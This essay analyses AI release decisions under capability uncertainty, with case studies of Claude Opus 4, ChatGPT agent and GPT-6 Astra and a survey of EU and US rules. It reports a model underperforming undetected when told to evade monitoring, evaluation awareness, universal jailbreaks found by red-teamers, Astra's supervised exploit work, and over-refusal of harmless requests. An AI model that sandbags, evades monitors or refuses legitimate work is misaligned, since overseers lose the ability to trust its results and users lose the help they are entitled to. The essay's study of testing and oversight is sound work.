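A developer can also limit access, for example by letting vetted security researchers use a model's full hacking ability while everyone else gets a restricted version. Defenders then benefit from the skill, but an attacker could still gain access by getting through the vetting or taking over a vetted user's account.

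Refusing release is the only choice that does not depend on safeguards against misuse by customers. It gives up all the benefits of the model. Some risk remains, because the developer's staff may still use the model and someone could steal the weights. The case for refusal is strongest when the developer plans to publish the weights.

### How much doubt justifies a precaution

A simple comparison of costs helps to explain why developers in doubt often choose safeguards. A precaution is worth taking if:

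> p × L × r > C

Here p is the probability that the model has the skill, and L is the expected loss if it has the skill and the developer releases it without the precaution. The precaution prevents a share r of that loss and costs C.

In an invented example, p is the probability that a model has the dangerous skill, and L, the loss from releasing it if it does, is $10 billion. Safeguards costing $50 million would prevent 80% of that loss, so they are worth having if p is above about 0.6%. Refusing release would prevent the whole loss but give up $1 billion in benefits. That is $950 million more than the safeguards cost, to prevent the remaining 20% of the loss, so refusal is better than safeguards only if p is above about 48%. If the safeguards would prevent only 20% of the loss, refusal becomes better than safeguards above about 12%.

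Nobody has reliable values for these quantities, so the table gives only rough guidance. "Severe" means harm such as mass deaths or lasting damage to critical infrastructure.

| Evidence of the skill | Possible harm | Hosted model (release can be reversed) | Published weights (release cannot be reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far below the threshold on thorough tests | Limited | Release | Release |
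| Far below the threshold on thorough tests | Severe | Release with an expiry date | Publish only if the model also fails after fine-tuning for the skill |
| Close to the threshold, or tests disagree | Limited | Release with monitoring and keep testing | Test further first |
| Close to the threshold, or tests disagree | Severe | Treat as capable and limit the riskiest uses | Do not publish |
| Clearly above the threshold | Limited | Release with safeguards | Publish only if the benefits clearly outweigh the harm |
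| Clearly above the threshold | Severe | Release only if the safeguards survive serious attack; otherwise refuse | Do not publish |

### Claude Opus 4: close to the limit

In May 2025, Anthropic faced the situation in the fourth row of this table. It had to decide whether Claude Opus 4 could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education obtain or make a biological weapon. In one trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring such a weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and people who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much.

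Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the danger. That seems right, because the groups were small and both averages had a margin of 13 points either side, so the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8.

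Other evidence was mixed. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% would have counted as ruling the skill out, and a score above 80% as showing that the model had it. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Outside specialists thought the model substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but everyone in the trial still made critical errors.

Anthropic released Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include filters against weapons-related answers and stronger security for the weights. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said the company wanted to "bias towards caution", according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 also scored between 50% and 80% on both virology tasks, but Anthropic released it without the extra protections, partly because its ratio in the planning trial was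 only 1.70. The decision therefore depended on judgement as well as the numerical limits.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company acted early because it wanted the protections ready before they became necessary and expected to improve them through use. Anthropic also said it might remove them if further tests cleared the model. In February 2026, however, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, but it still could not say whether they had definitively crossed its thresholds.

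### ChatGPT agent: many small steps

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and run code for its user. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI rated the product High in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, but said it had no definitive evidence that the product could do this.

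The agent did no better than earlier models on a set of virology questions. On ten questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which probably exaggerates the difference. Seven experts thought the agent could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could delay a somewhat experienced person by months.

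OpenAI gave the rating mainly because its previous models were already close to the threshold, and a series of small improvements could carry a model across it. A developer who compares each model only with the one before might never see an increase large enough to act on. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) called releasing the agent without comprehensive protections "deeply irresponsible", even though he could not say for sure that the agent was dangerous. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* praised the decision as an example for other developers.

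More than a year later, OpenAI's biology rating for GPT-6 Astra was still precautionary. OpenAI had given GPT-5 the same rating in almost the same words. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that laboratory studies with novices may still change the conclusion. GPT-6 Astra scored above OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of four tests, but two of those three may now be too easy to be informative.

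On one of those two, the model answered 63% of the questions correctly. It reached the 80% threshold only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90%. Counting them this way avoids mistaking a refusal for a lack of skill, but it also means that training a model to refuse more can raise its danger rating. Testing a version trained not to refuse, as OpenAI did for its harder biology tests, would be more informative.

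### GPT-6 Astra: doubt resolved in a month

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical cyber rating for Astra. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had preliminary test results and expert opinion but had not reached a firm conclusion. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training.

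OpenAI then looked for proof using ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but it might have learned about some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a test from 20 newer ones. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and it used two previously unknown flaws.

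The most direct evidence came from laboratory attacks on real, widely used software. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety and checked its results but could not give it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke out of a browser's protections, though the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

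OpenAI gave Astra the Critical rating on 1 September and released it two days later with stronger safeguards. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. AISI's later results on Zero Energy are consistent with the rating, so the August precaution turned out to be justified.

Irregular's tests alone might not have settled whether the model had the dangerous skill, since they produced no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular tested the model without internet access, while OpenAI's experts gave it web access, source code and up to 64 helper agents. The targets also differed, so it is hard to say how much the extra help mattered.

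OpenAI resolved its doubt about hacking in less than a month, while its doubt about biology has lasted more than a year. A laboratory can safely find out within days whether a browser attack works, but to learn whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, researchers have to rely on harmless substitutes and slow trials with people.

### From "the model cannot" to "users cannot get it to"

Once a developer treats a model as capable, it can no longer justify release by arguing that the model lacks the dangerous skill. Its argument has to cover the whole product: the model's trained refusals, the filters around it, the monitoring of accounts and the security of the weights. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI claimed that with these protections, "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model".

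A model may be able to do much more than ordinary users can get it to do. With its ordinary safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of a set of tasks that asked for a working demonstration of an attack. With the settings for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. The lower figure is relevant to what ordinary users can get, but a capability certificate based on it would have been badly wrong.

The evidence for the new claim comes mostly from people trying to find jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that get around a model's restrictions. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI recruited 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety. They made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded the company's internal risk limits. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses behind these or decided on review that the content was allowed. Over four rounds of testing, AISI found seven universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests,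 and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they exploited.

OpenAI also tested the protected product on people with scientific training outside biology. They took a one-hour quiz about making anthrax or abrin, a plant poison, with or without the agent. Average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% for abrin and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% for anthrax. The study had too few people to detect anything but a large effect, so it is weak evidence against a smaller one.

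Universal jailbreaks matter because ordinary ones are unreliable. On the hardest prompts, the agent's own training led it to answer safely 87.9% of the time. On a separate set of difficult examples, the monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content. If the two layers failed independently, about 2% of attempts would get through both (0.121 × 0.162 ≈ 0.02). The rate would be higher if the same trick tends to get past both layers. At 2%, an attacker who needed 20 different answers would have to make about 1,000 attempts on average, risking a ban throughout. A universal jailbreak could make most of those attempts unnecessary.

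### Tests of safeguards are snapshots too

The new argument is open to the same objection as the old one, because a failed attack, like a failed capability test, proves only that one method did not work. The seven universal attacks on ChatGPT agent were possible before AISI found them, and OpenAI acknowledged that people might discover others after release. Another tester, FAR.AI, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours of work over two weeks, and attackers have much longer than that.

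The newer model, GPT-6 Astra, has the same problem. Four private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, but OpenAI's own searches found several that got the model to help develop attacks. OpenAI has countered these, but that is little evidence about whether untried jailbreaks would work.

The best reply is that a developer can watch a hosted model, so it has a chance to notice and fix a safeguard that someone defeats. If an inability argument turns out to be wrong, every user already has access to the skill, and there may be nothing in place to stop them. Anthropic described how this monitoring and repair should work for Opus 4. Filters block dangerous answers as the model writes them, and slower systems check conversations afterwards. The company pays outsiders to report universal jailbreaks and looks for others on public forums and black markets. When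 it finds one, it can use a language model to write many variations of the attack and train a better filter on them. The company aimed to strengthen its filters within days to weeks.

This reply is good for biology, where an attacker would probably need repeated help over weeks or months, but much weaker for hacking. GPT-6 Astra produced its operating system attack in under 12 hours, and a user who obtained a working attack program could keep it after the developer closed the gap.

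The developer also has to notice the misuse. A careful attacker could keep a jailbreak private and spread harmless-looking requests over several accounts. Privacy rules can limit how long a developer keeps customers' conversations, which makes such patterns harder to see. If the weights are public or stolen, the developer cannot monitor how the model is used or repair its safeguards.

Restrictions on users also give limited protection against a model that acts on its own. OpenAI added a system that monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task, but OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the system intervenes. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform without being detected. Monitoring and repair therefore support a claim about misuse better than a claim that the model will always stay under control.

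An outside certifier may be unable to check the protections at all. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique of OpenAI's system card, objected that the company had not said whether its High security controls were in place. It added that a claim that they were would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside" because the standard was so vague. A regulator that accepts the argument that safeguards make a model safe would need access to the systems and the records of failures, as well as the test results.

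### The costs of caution

Safeguards also block legitimate work. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. On difficult examples, about 35% of what the ChatGPT agent monitor flagged was not dangerous. OpenAI chose this balance because it preferred false alarms to missed dangers.

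Safeguards can also disrupt work that has nothing to do with the danger. OpenAI warned that Astra's monitors might pause or stop long tasks that did not appear to involve security. In hacking, for example, a refusal can even reduce safety if it keeps a defender from finding a flaw before an attacker does. Giving vetted users access reduces this problem, but it does not help defenders who don't yet have that access.

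Precautionary ratings can also become less informative when several models receive the same one. OpenAI has rated ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra High for biology, so a customer or regulator can't tell from the rating alone which is the most dangerous. The next level up, Critical, still separates models, since Astra stayed below its thresholds on all four of OpenAI's current biology tests. Anthropic also found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument to outsiders for industry-wide action. A government may hesitate to impose costs on every company just because one company can't rule out a dangerous skill.

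In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that developers should not wait for better science before setting any rules. Mature risk management could take decades, he wrote, and neither halting AI nor leaving it unrestricted for that long was appealing. He proposed that companies adopt imperfect commitments early and improve them through use, much as they do with their products. Critics should then ask how often a company revises its rules and whether it resolves the open questions, rather than demand full rigour from the start.

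Anthropic took this approach with Claude Opus 4. It put protections in place before it knew whether the model needed them, and expected to fix their faults as it used them. Developers learn much about their safeguards from real use, which is also a reason not to refuse every release until the evidence is complete. This argument is weaker when the first mistake could be catastrophic or the developer cannot withdraw the model.

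Revision can also weaken a commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the February 2026 version dropped several earlier promises, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic argued that keeping such a promise while competitors went ahead would not make the world safer. Karnofsky supported the change and now thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake.

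Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one purpose of the original commitments was to make companies work urgently on protections, and that the commitments did not have to be unbreakable to do this. But a company that can relax a rule whenever it becomes expensive has less reason to prepare to meet it. A developer that adds protections as a precaution could reduce this problem by stating at the outset what evidence would allow it to remove them and who outside the company would check that evidence.

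## Writing the approval rule: what current laws and policies require

A developer can promise to let outsiders check its evidence, but a rule has to specify what they may check, when, and what happens if they disagree with the developer. As of early December 2026, neither European nor American law required developers to get government approval before releasing a model. The European Union and some American states require developers to assess dangerous capabilities and report on them. The US government tests models when developers invite it to, and members of Congress have proposed stricter rules.

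The table compares the main rules and proposals. A dash marks a point that public accounts leave open.

| Rule and status | Who tests, and when | Access and elicitation | What a pass permits | When it lapses | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety chapter: optional to sign, but the AI Act behind it is binding | Developer and outside evaluators, before release | State-of-the-art elicitation, usually with at least 20 business days | Release, once the developer finds the risk acceptable | After set triggers, and every six months for top models, with exceptions | Developer, or the European Commission |
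| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: enacted | Developer, with outsiders optional | Developer decides | Nothing, since release needs no pass | No fixed date | Nobody under these laws, which rely on penalties |
| US cyber tests: voluntary | Federal agencies, up to 30 days before wider sharing | Classified | No formal permission | — | Nobody under the framework |
| Companies' September pledge: not legally binding | Developer and an outside auditor or evaluator | — | Nothing | — | Developer |
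| FRONTIER Act: bill | Licensed independent organisations | — | Nothing, since release needs no approval | — | Commerce secretary |
| MONITOR Act: bill | New Commerce Department regulator, before release | — | Release | — | The regulator |
| SAFE AI Act: discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | — | — | — | New Commerce Department regulator |
| American AI Security Act: bill | National Security Agency, for 30 to 60 days before release | The model, plus details of its training and tests | Release, once the developer follows the agency's recommendations | On substantial modification | — |

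### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, such as major cyberattacks or loss of control. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary. For companies that sign, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow it.

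The code's elicitation clause is much more demanding than anything in California's law. Testers must use at least state-of-the-art methods to minimise both weak elicitation and sandbagging. Examples in the code include larger token budgets, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompting. Testers must match the skill of the attackers in the developer's risk scenarios. They must also set up the model as people are likely to use it, including in software that already runs similar models. The first hacking test of GPT-4 Turbo, in which the model scored 5%, might well have failed that last requirement if better scaffolds were already in use.

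The code treats at least 20 business days as suitable for most tests, five times what SecureBio had with Astra. Testers should also get enough computing power for long and repeated runs and, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. NPR reports that the AI Act itself only recommends outside evaluators. Companies that sign the code, however, must use them unless the model is no riskier than an accepted one or an early search finds nobody qualified. If the search finds nobody, they must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty.

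Signatories must also apply a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, safeguards that fail and later improvements in capability. The code gives no number or formula for this margin. The developer must describe it in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for release would no longer hold, which comes close to an expiry clause written by the developer.

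For its most capable models, a developer must update the report at least every six months, but it can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed. This exception fits latent skills badly because a model with the same weights might seem to qualify even if outsiders have learned to get much more from it. Another clause narrows this gap by requiring an update when new developments undermine the earlier tests or materially improve testing methods, though the developer has to notice those developments and decide that they matter.

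A second exception covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, a comparison based partly on lightweight benchmarks. A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the code's full assessment, provided there are no other reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. If the reference model later loses that status, the developer has six months to find another or fully assess the newer model. A skill that everyone missed in the older model could therefore go unexamined in the newer one for some time.

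The developer, not the AI Office, decides whether to release a model. It normally submits its report by the release date, though the AI Office may let it send the full version up to 15 business days later. The Commission's powers matter mostly after release. It began enforcing the Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office can commission independent evaluations that include access to source code, and can fine companies up to 3% of global annual turnover, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Act also lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 93*.

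### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). These companies must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set capability thresholds, assess models against them and use outside testers. By the time they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

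The law sets no minimum for how hard testers must try to elicit a model's skills, so a developer that promised only light elicitation could apparently comply by doing just that. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This ban may deter a company from calling a barely tested model safe, but it does not require better testing.

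The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares a federal draft with SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both state laws generally require actual harm before an event counts as a "critical safety incident". The exception, in SB 53, is when a model deceives its developer to escape controls outside a test, which counts even without actual harm. If an outsider showed that a released model could do far more than its developer had reported, that would not usually trigger a mandatory incident report, which is a weakness in any system that depends on incidents to reveal latent skills.

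In September 2026, California also passed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors will have to register and follow conflict-of-interest rules, but that developers do not have to hire one. However, an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability.

Governor Gavin Newsom then ordered experts to consider further measures, including placing independent verifiers inside AI companies and counting events like the Hugging Face attack as critical safety incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

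### Federal tests and a forced withdrawal

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government test advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finished the framework by its August deadline. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

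In early August, the administration had not said publicly what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Outsiders therefore could not tell how much elicitation a good result was based on.

Meanwhile, in June, the government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to end public access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. Members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis. In a letter quoted by MeriTalk, five Democratic senators warned that an unpredictable process would push customers towards Chinese open models, and asked for a process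 set out in statute. A government can thus withdraw a model without a published test, which leaves the developer unable to prepare for the decision or show that it was wrong.

On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a promise that their companies would monitor their models' capabilities and work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Senator Adam Schiff replied that competition makes voluntary safeguards hard to sustain, because a company that takes more care risks falling behind.

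### The bills before Congress

The main proposals differ in who bears the burden of proof. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would license independent organisations to assess companies' practices. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The government would therefore need evidence of danger to act. Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require approval before an advanced model is released, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). If tests could neither confirm nor rule out a dangerous skill, the FRONTIER Act would probably allow the release, while a regulator under the MONITOR Act could refuse it.

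Representative Lori Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would override only weaker state laws and add audits of AI systems that help build other AI systems. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Transformer notes that the revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards.

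The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. Transformer reports that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and several generations of models could come out before then.

The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it without them if the agency missed its deadline. This would protect companies from indefinite delay, but if the agency were understaffed, developers could release models before it finished testing them.

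The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that the release checks in another proposal would be only as strong as the government's testing centre, which would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every major release. It adds that government tests might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five leading developers.

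### What companies promise about elicitation

Where the law leaves elicitation to developers, their own policies set the standard. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic asked testers to show that people with the resources of realistic attackers could not get useful results. It called for tests on a version of the model without safety training, and asked testers to consider what scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting might add. OpenAI set a similar aim in its April 2025 framework, using the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refused. It gave fine-tuning as an example of what to add if it planned to publish the weights. Google DeepMind made a looser commitment in its February 2025 framework, saying it would seek to give the model suitable scaffolds so that the tests would reflect the systems people were likely to build with it.

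Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses are similar in aim to the European one, and OpenAI sensibly links fine-tuning to access. But none of the three specified a token budget, a number of attempts or when testers had done enough. The companies can also rewrite their own clauses. Anthropic has done so several times since 2024, so its wording from that year is not a reliable guide to its current duties.

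How companies test their models may be more informative than what they promise. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight companies' reports on their tests against the European clause. It recorded details such as flexible token limits in hacking tests and results counted over five attempts in weapons-related tests. A regulator could require every developer to report such details in the same form.

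### What each kind of access can settle

An evaluator with more time can run more tests, but some questions stay out of reach without deeper access.

| What the evaluator gets | What it can help to settle |
|---|---|
| The product with its safeguards on | What ordinary users can get from it now |
| A version trained not to refuse | Whether refusals hid a skill |
| Permission to fine-tune | Whether training brings out a skill that prompting missed or the model withheld |
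| The weights and internal activity | Whether there are signs of deliberate underperformance |
| Earlier checkpoints and training records | When a score changed, and what training came just before |

An evaluator who can only send prompts and read the answers has "black-box" access, which covers the first two rows. Outsiders often get little more than this. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often have only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. By then the developer has usually finished training and may have announced a release date, so a worrying result is hard to act on.

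Late testing also hides how the model came to behave as it does. For example, a model might solve 40% of a set of hacking challenges in October, while the version the developer plans to release in November solves only 12%. An evaluator who saw only the November version would report that the model is weak at hacking. One who had followed the training could examine what the developer changed between the two versions and test whether those changes removed the skill or trained the model not to show it.

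Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators should have "white-box" access, meaning access to a model's internal workings as well as its answers. The reason it gives is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which can make its test answers a poor guide to its behaviour after release.

### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research also wants outsiders to review how a developer trained its model. A developer may be unable to publish the evidence for a safety claim without revealing trade secrets, but Apollo argues that an independent reviewer can examine that evidence and publish only the conclusion. Apollo accepts that developers know their own training far better than an outsider could, but thinks that detecting a scheming model takes different skills. An outside group could develop those skills and use them at several companies if such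 reviews became normal practice. Apollo is itself an evaluator and would benefit from that, although this does not make its argument wrong.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced the first partnership of this kind, with the consulting firm Accenture. The evaluators will have access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI is interested in a similar arrangement. NPR points out that Accenture also has a business deal with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other companies. This gives Accenture a commercial reason to avoid embarrassing Anthropic.

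Even an evaluator that takes no payment can depend on a developer. METR has disclosed that receiving free computing power and access to unreleased models gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may also come to share their assumptions, which could make them less likely to try methods that others have missed. A regulator could reduce these problems by choosing the evaluators, rotating them between companies and paying them from a levy on all developers.

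Developers worry about leaks of their weights and training methods. Evaluators have to protect their test questions, because a developer could train a model on them and make the next result meaningless. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside testing has to protect both sides' secrets. The European code provides some of this protection by forbidding developers to store or analyse outside evaluators' test runs without express permission. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) add that evaluations which go beyond black-box access need their own security measures, because each new way to reach the weights could also be used to steal them.

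A shortage of qualified evaluators may limit embedded evaluation more than secrecy does. Few people have the skills, and those who work inside one company cannot easily test another's models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessment as a relatively new field and thinks outsiders are most useful when a model is near or past a dangerous threshold. If evaluators are scarce, concentrating them on those models seems reasonable, as long as someone other than the developer decides which models those are.

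### A model clause

Existing documents already contain parts of a good approval clause. The European code requires a margin and a list of conditions that would undermine the case for release. AISI has listed events that should prompt a retest, and Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state their assumptions. METR (2025) has even published sample wording for a company policy under the European code, which anyone may copy. A clause for a hosted model might read:

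> 1. The developer may offer checkpoint [number] through its own servers until [a date six months after the test]. This permission is not a finding that the model is safe.
> 2. The permission is based on tests by [an independent evaluator] of that checkpoint without its safeguards. The testers fine-tuned the model for the dangerous task, used the tools and scaffolds in Annex A, and allowed each attempt twice as many tokens as the attacker in Annex B could buy on the test date. Annex C lists the assumptions they could not check.
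> 3. With the most successful method, the upper 95% confidence limit on the model's success rate was below half the threshold in Annex B.
> 4. The developer must obtain a new test before it changes the weights, adds tools, raises token limits or lets customers fine-tune the model. It must also obtain one within 30 days if the price per token halves, a published method raises scores on similar tasks by 5 percentage points, or a serious incident involves this model or a similar one.
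> 5. The permission ends if the model fails a new test, the developer misses a deadline for one, or the weights become public. The regulator may suspend it immediately if it has credible evidence that the model exceeds the limit in paragraph 3.

The doubled token budget allows for prices falling fourfold a year, which would halve them over the six months. Under the margin in paragraph 3, if the threshold is a 20% success rate, the upper limit has to be below 10%. The model would pass with no successes in 29 independent attempts, or with one success in 46.

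A regulator could instead write "The model is safe for release." Suppose that four months later, a researcher publishes a scaffold that raises the model's success rate from 3% to 35%. Under this short clause, the developer can argue that the approval still stands because the new result breaks no stated condition, and the regulator would have to build a case for withdrawal from scratch. Under the longer clause, the regulator can suspend the permission immediately, and the developer has 30 days to obtain a new test.

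A developer that wants to publish the model's weights would need a different and much stricter clause than the longer one. The longer clause covers misuse by customers, so a model that might act on its own would need further conditions on monitoring and internal use. Frequent retests would also cost money and occupy evaluators, who are already scarce.

### Objections to release approval

Trump opposes new regulation in any form. In September 2026 he wrote that strict rules would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and he called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". His administration has tried to remove rules it considers a burden on innovation to keep the United States ahead of China, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Representative Erin Houchin has also warned against regulating the country into second place, in a statement quoted in FedScoop's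 *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, but she was objecting to a patchwork of state laws and supporting a federal bill.

Delaying releases for review would do real but limited harm. AISI estimates that closed models are four to seven months ahead of open ones in hacking, and the best open models are Chinese. A 60-day review could use up as much as half of that lead. If developers kept working during the reviews, delaying every American release by two months would shrink the lead of released American models by two months in total, not two months per release. The harm would be greater if defenders had to wait for a model that attackers could already match.

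Some supporters of regulation also doubt that a government can write lasting approval standards. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than the law. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he calls for a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Such a market could adopt new elicitation methods faster than a legislature. But if developers choose their own verifiers, they may prefer lenient ones, so the government would have to punish verifiers for bad work. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks turning liability for severe harm into a workable standard is the hardest part of the proposal it reviewed.

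A more fundamental objection is that the tests cannot justify the approval. AISI gave much the same reason for not certifying models. Official approval could also lead customers to trust a pass more than they would trust a company's report. Supporters can answer that developers already release models on the basis of these tests, and that a company with a product to sell is the wrong party to judge a doubtful result. That is a good argument for moving the decision to a regulator, but only if the regulator can refuse, gets enough time and access to test properly, and does not describe its permission as proof of safety.
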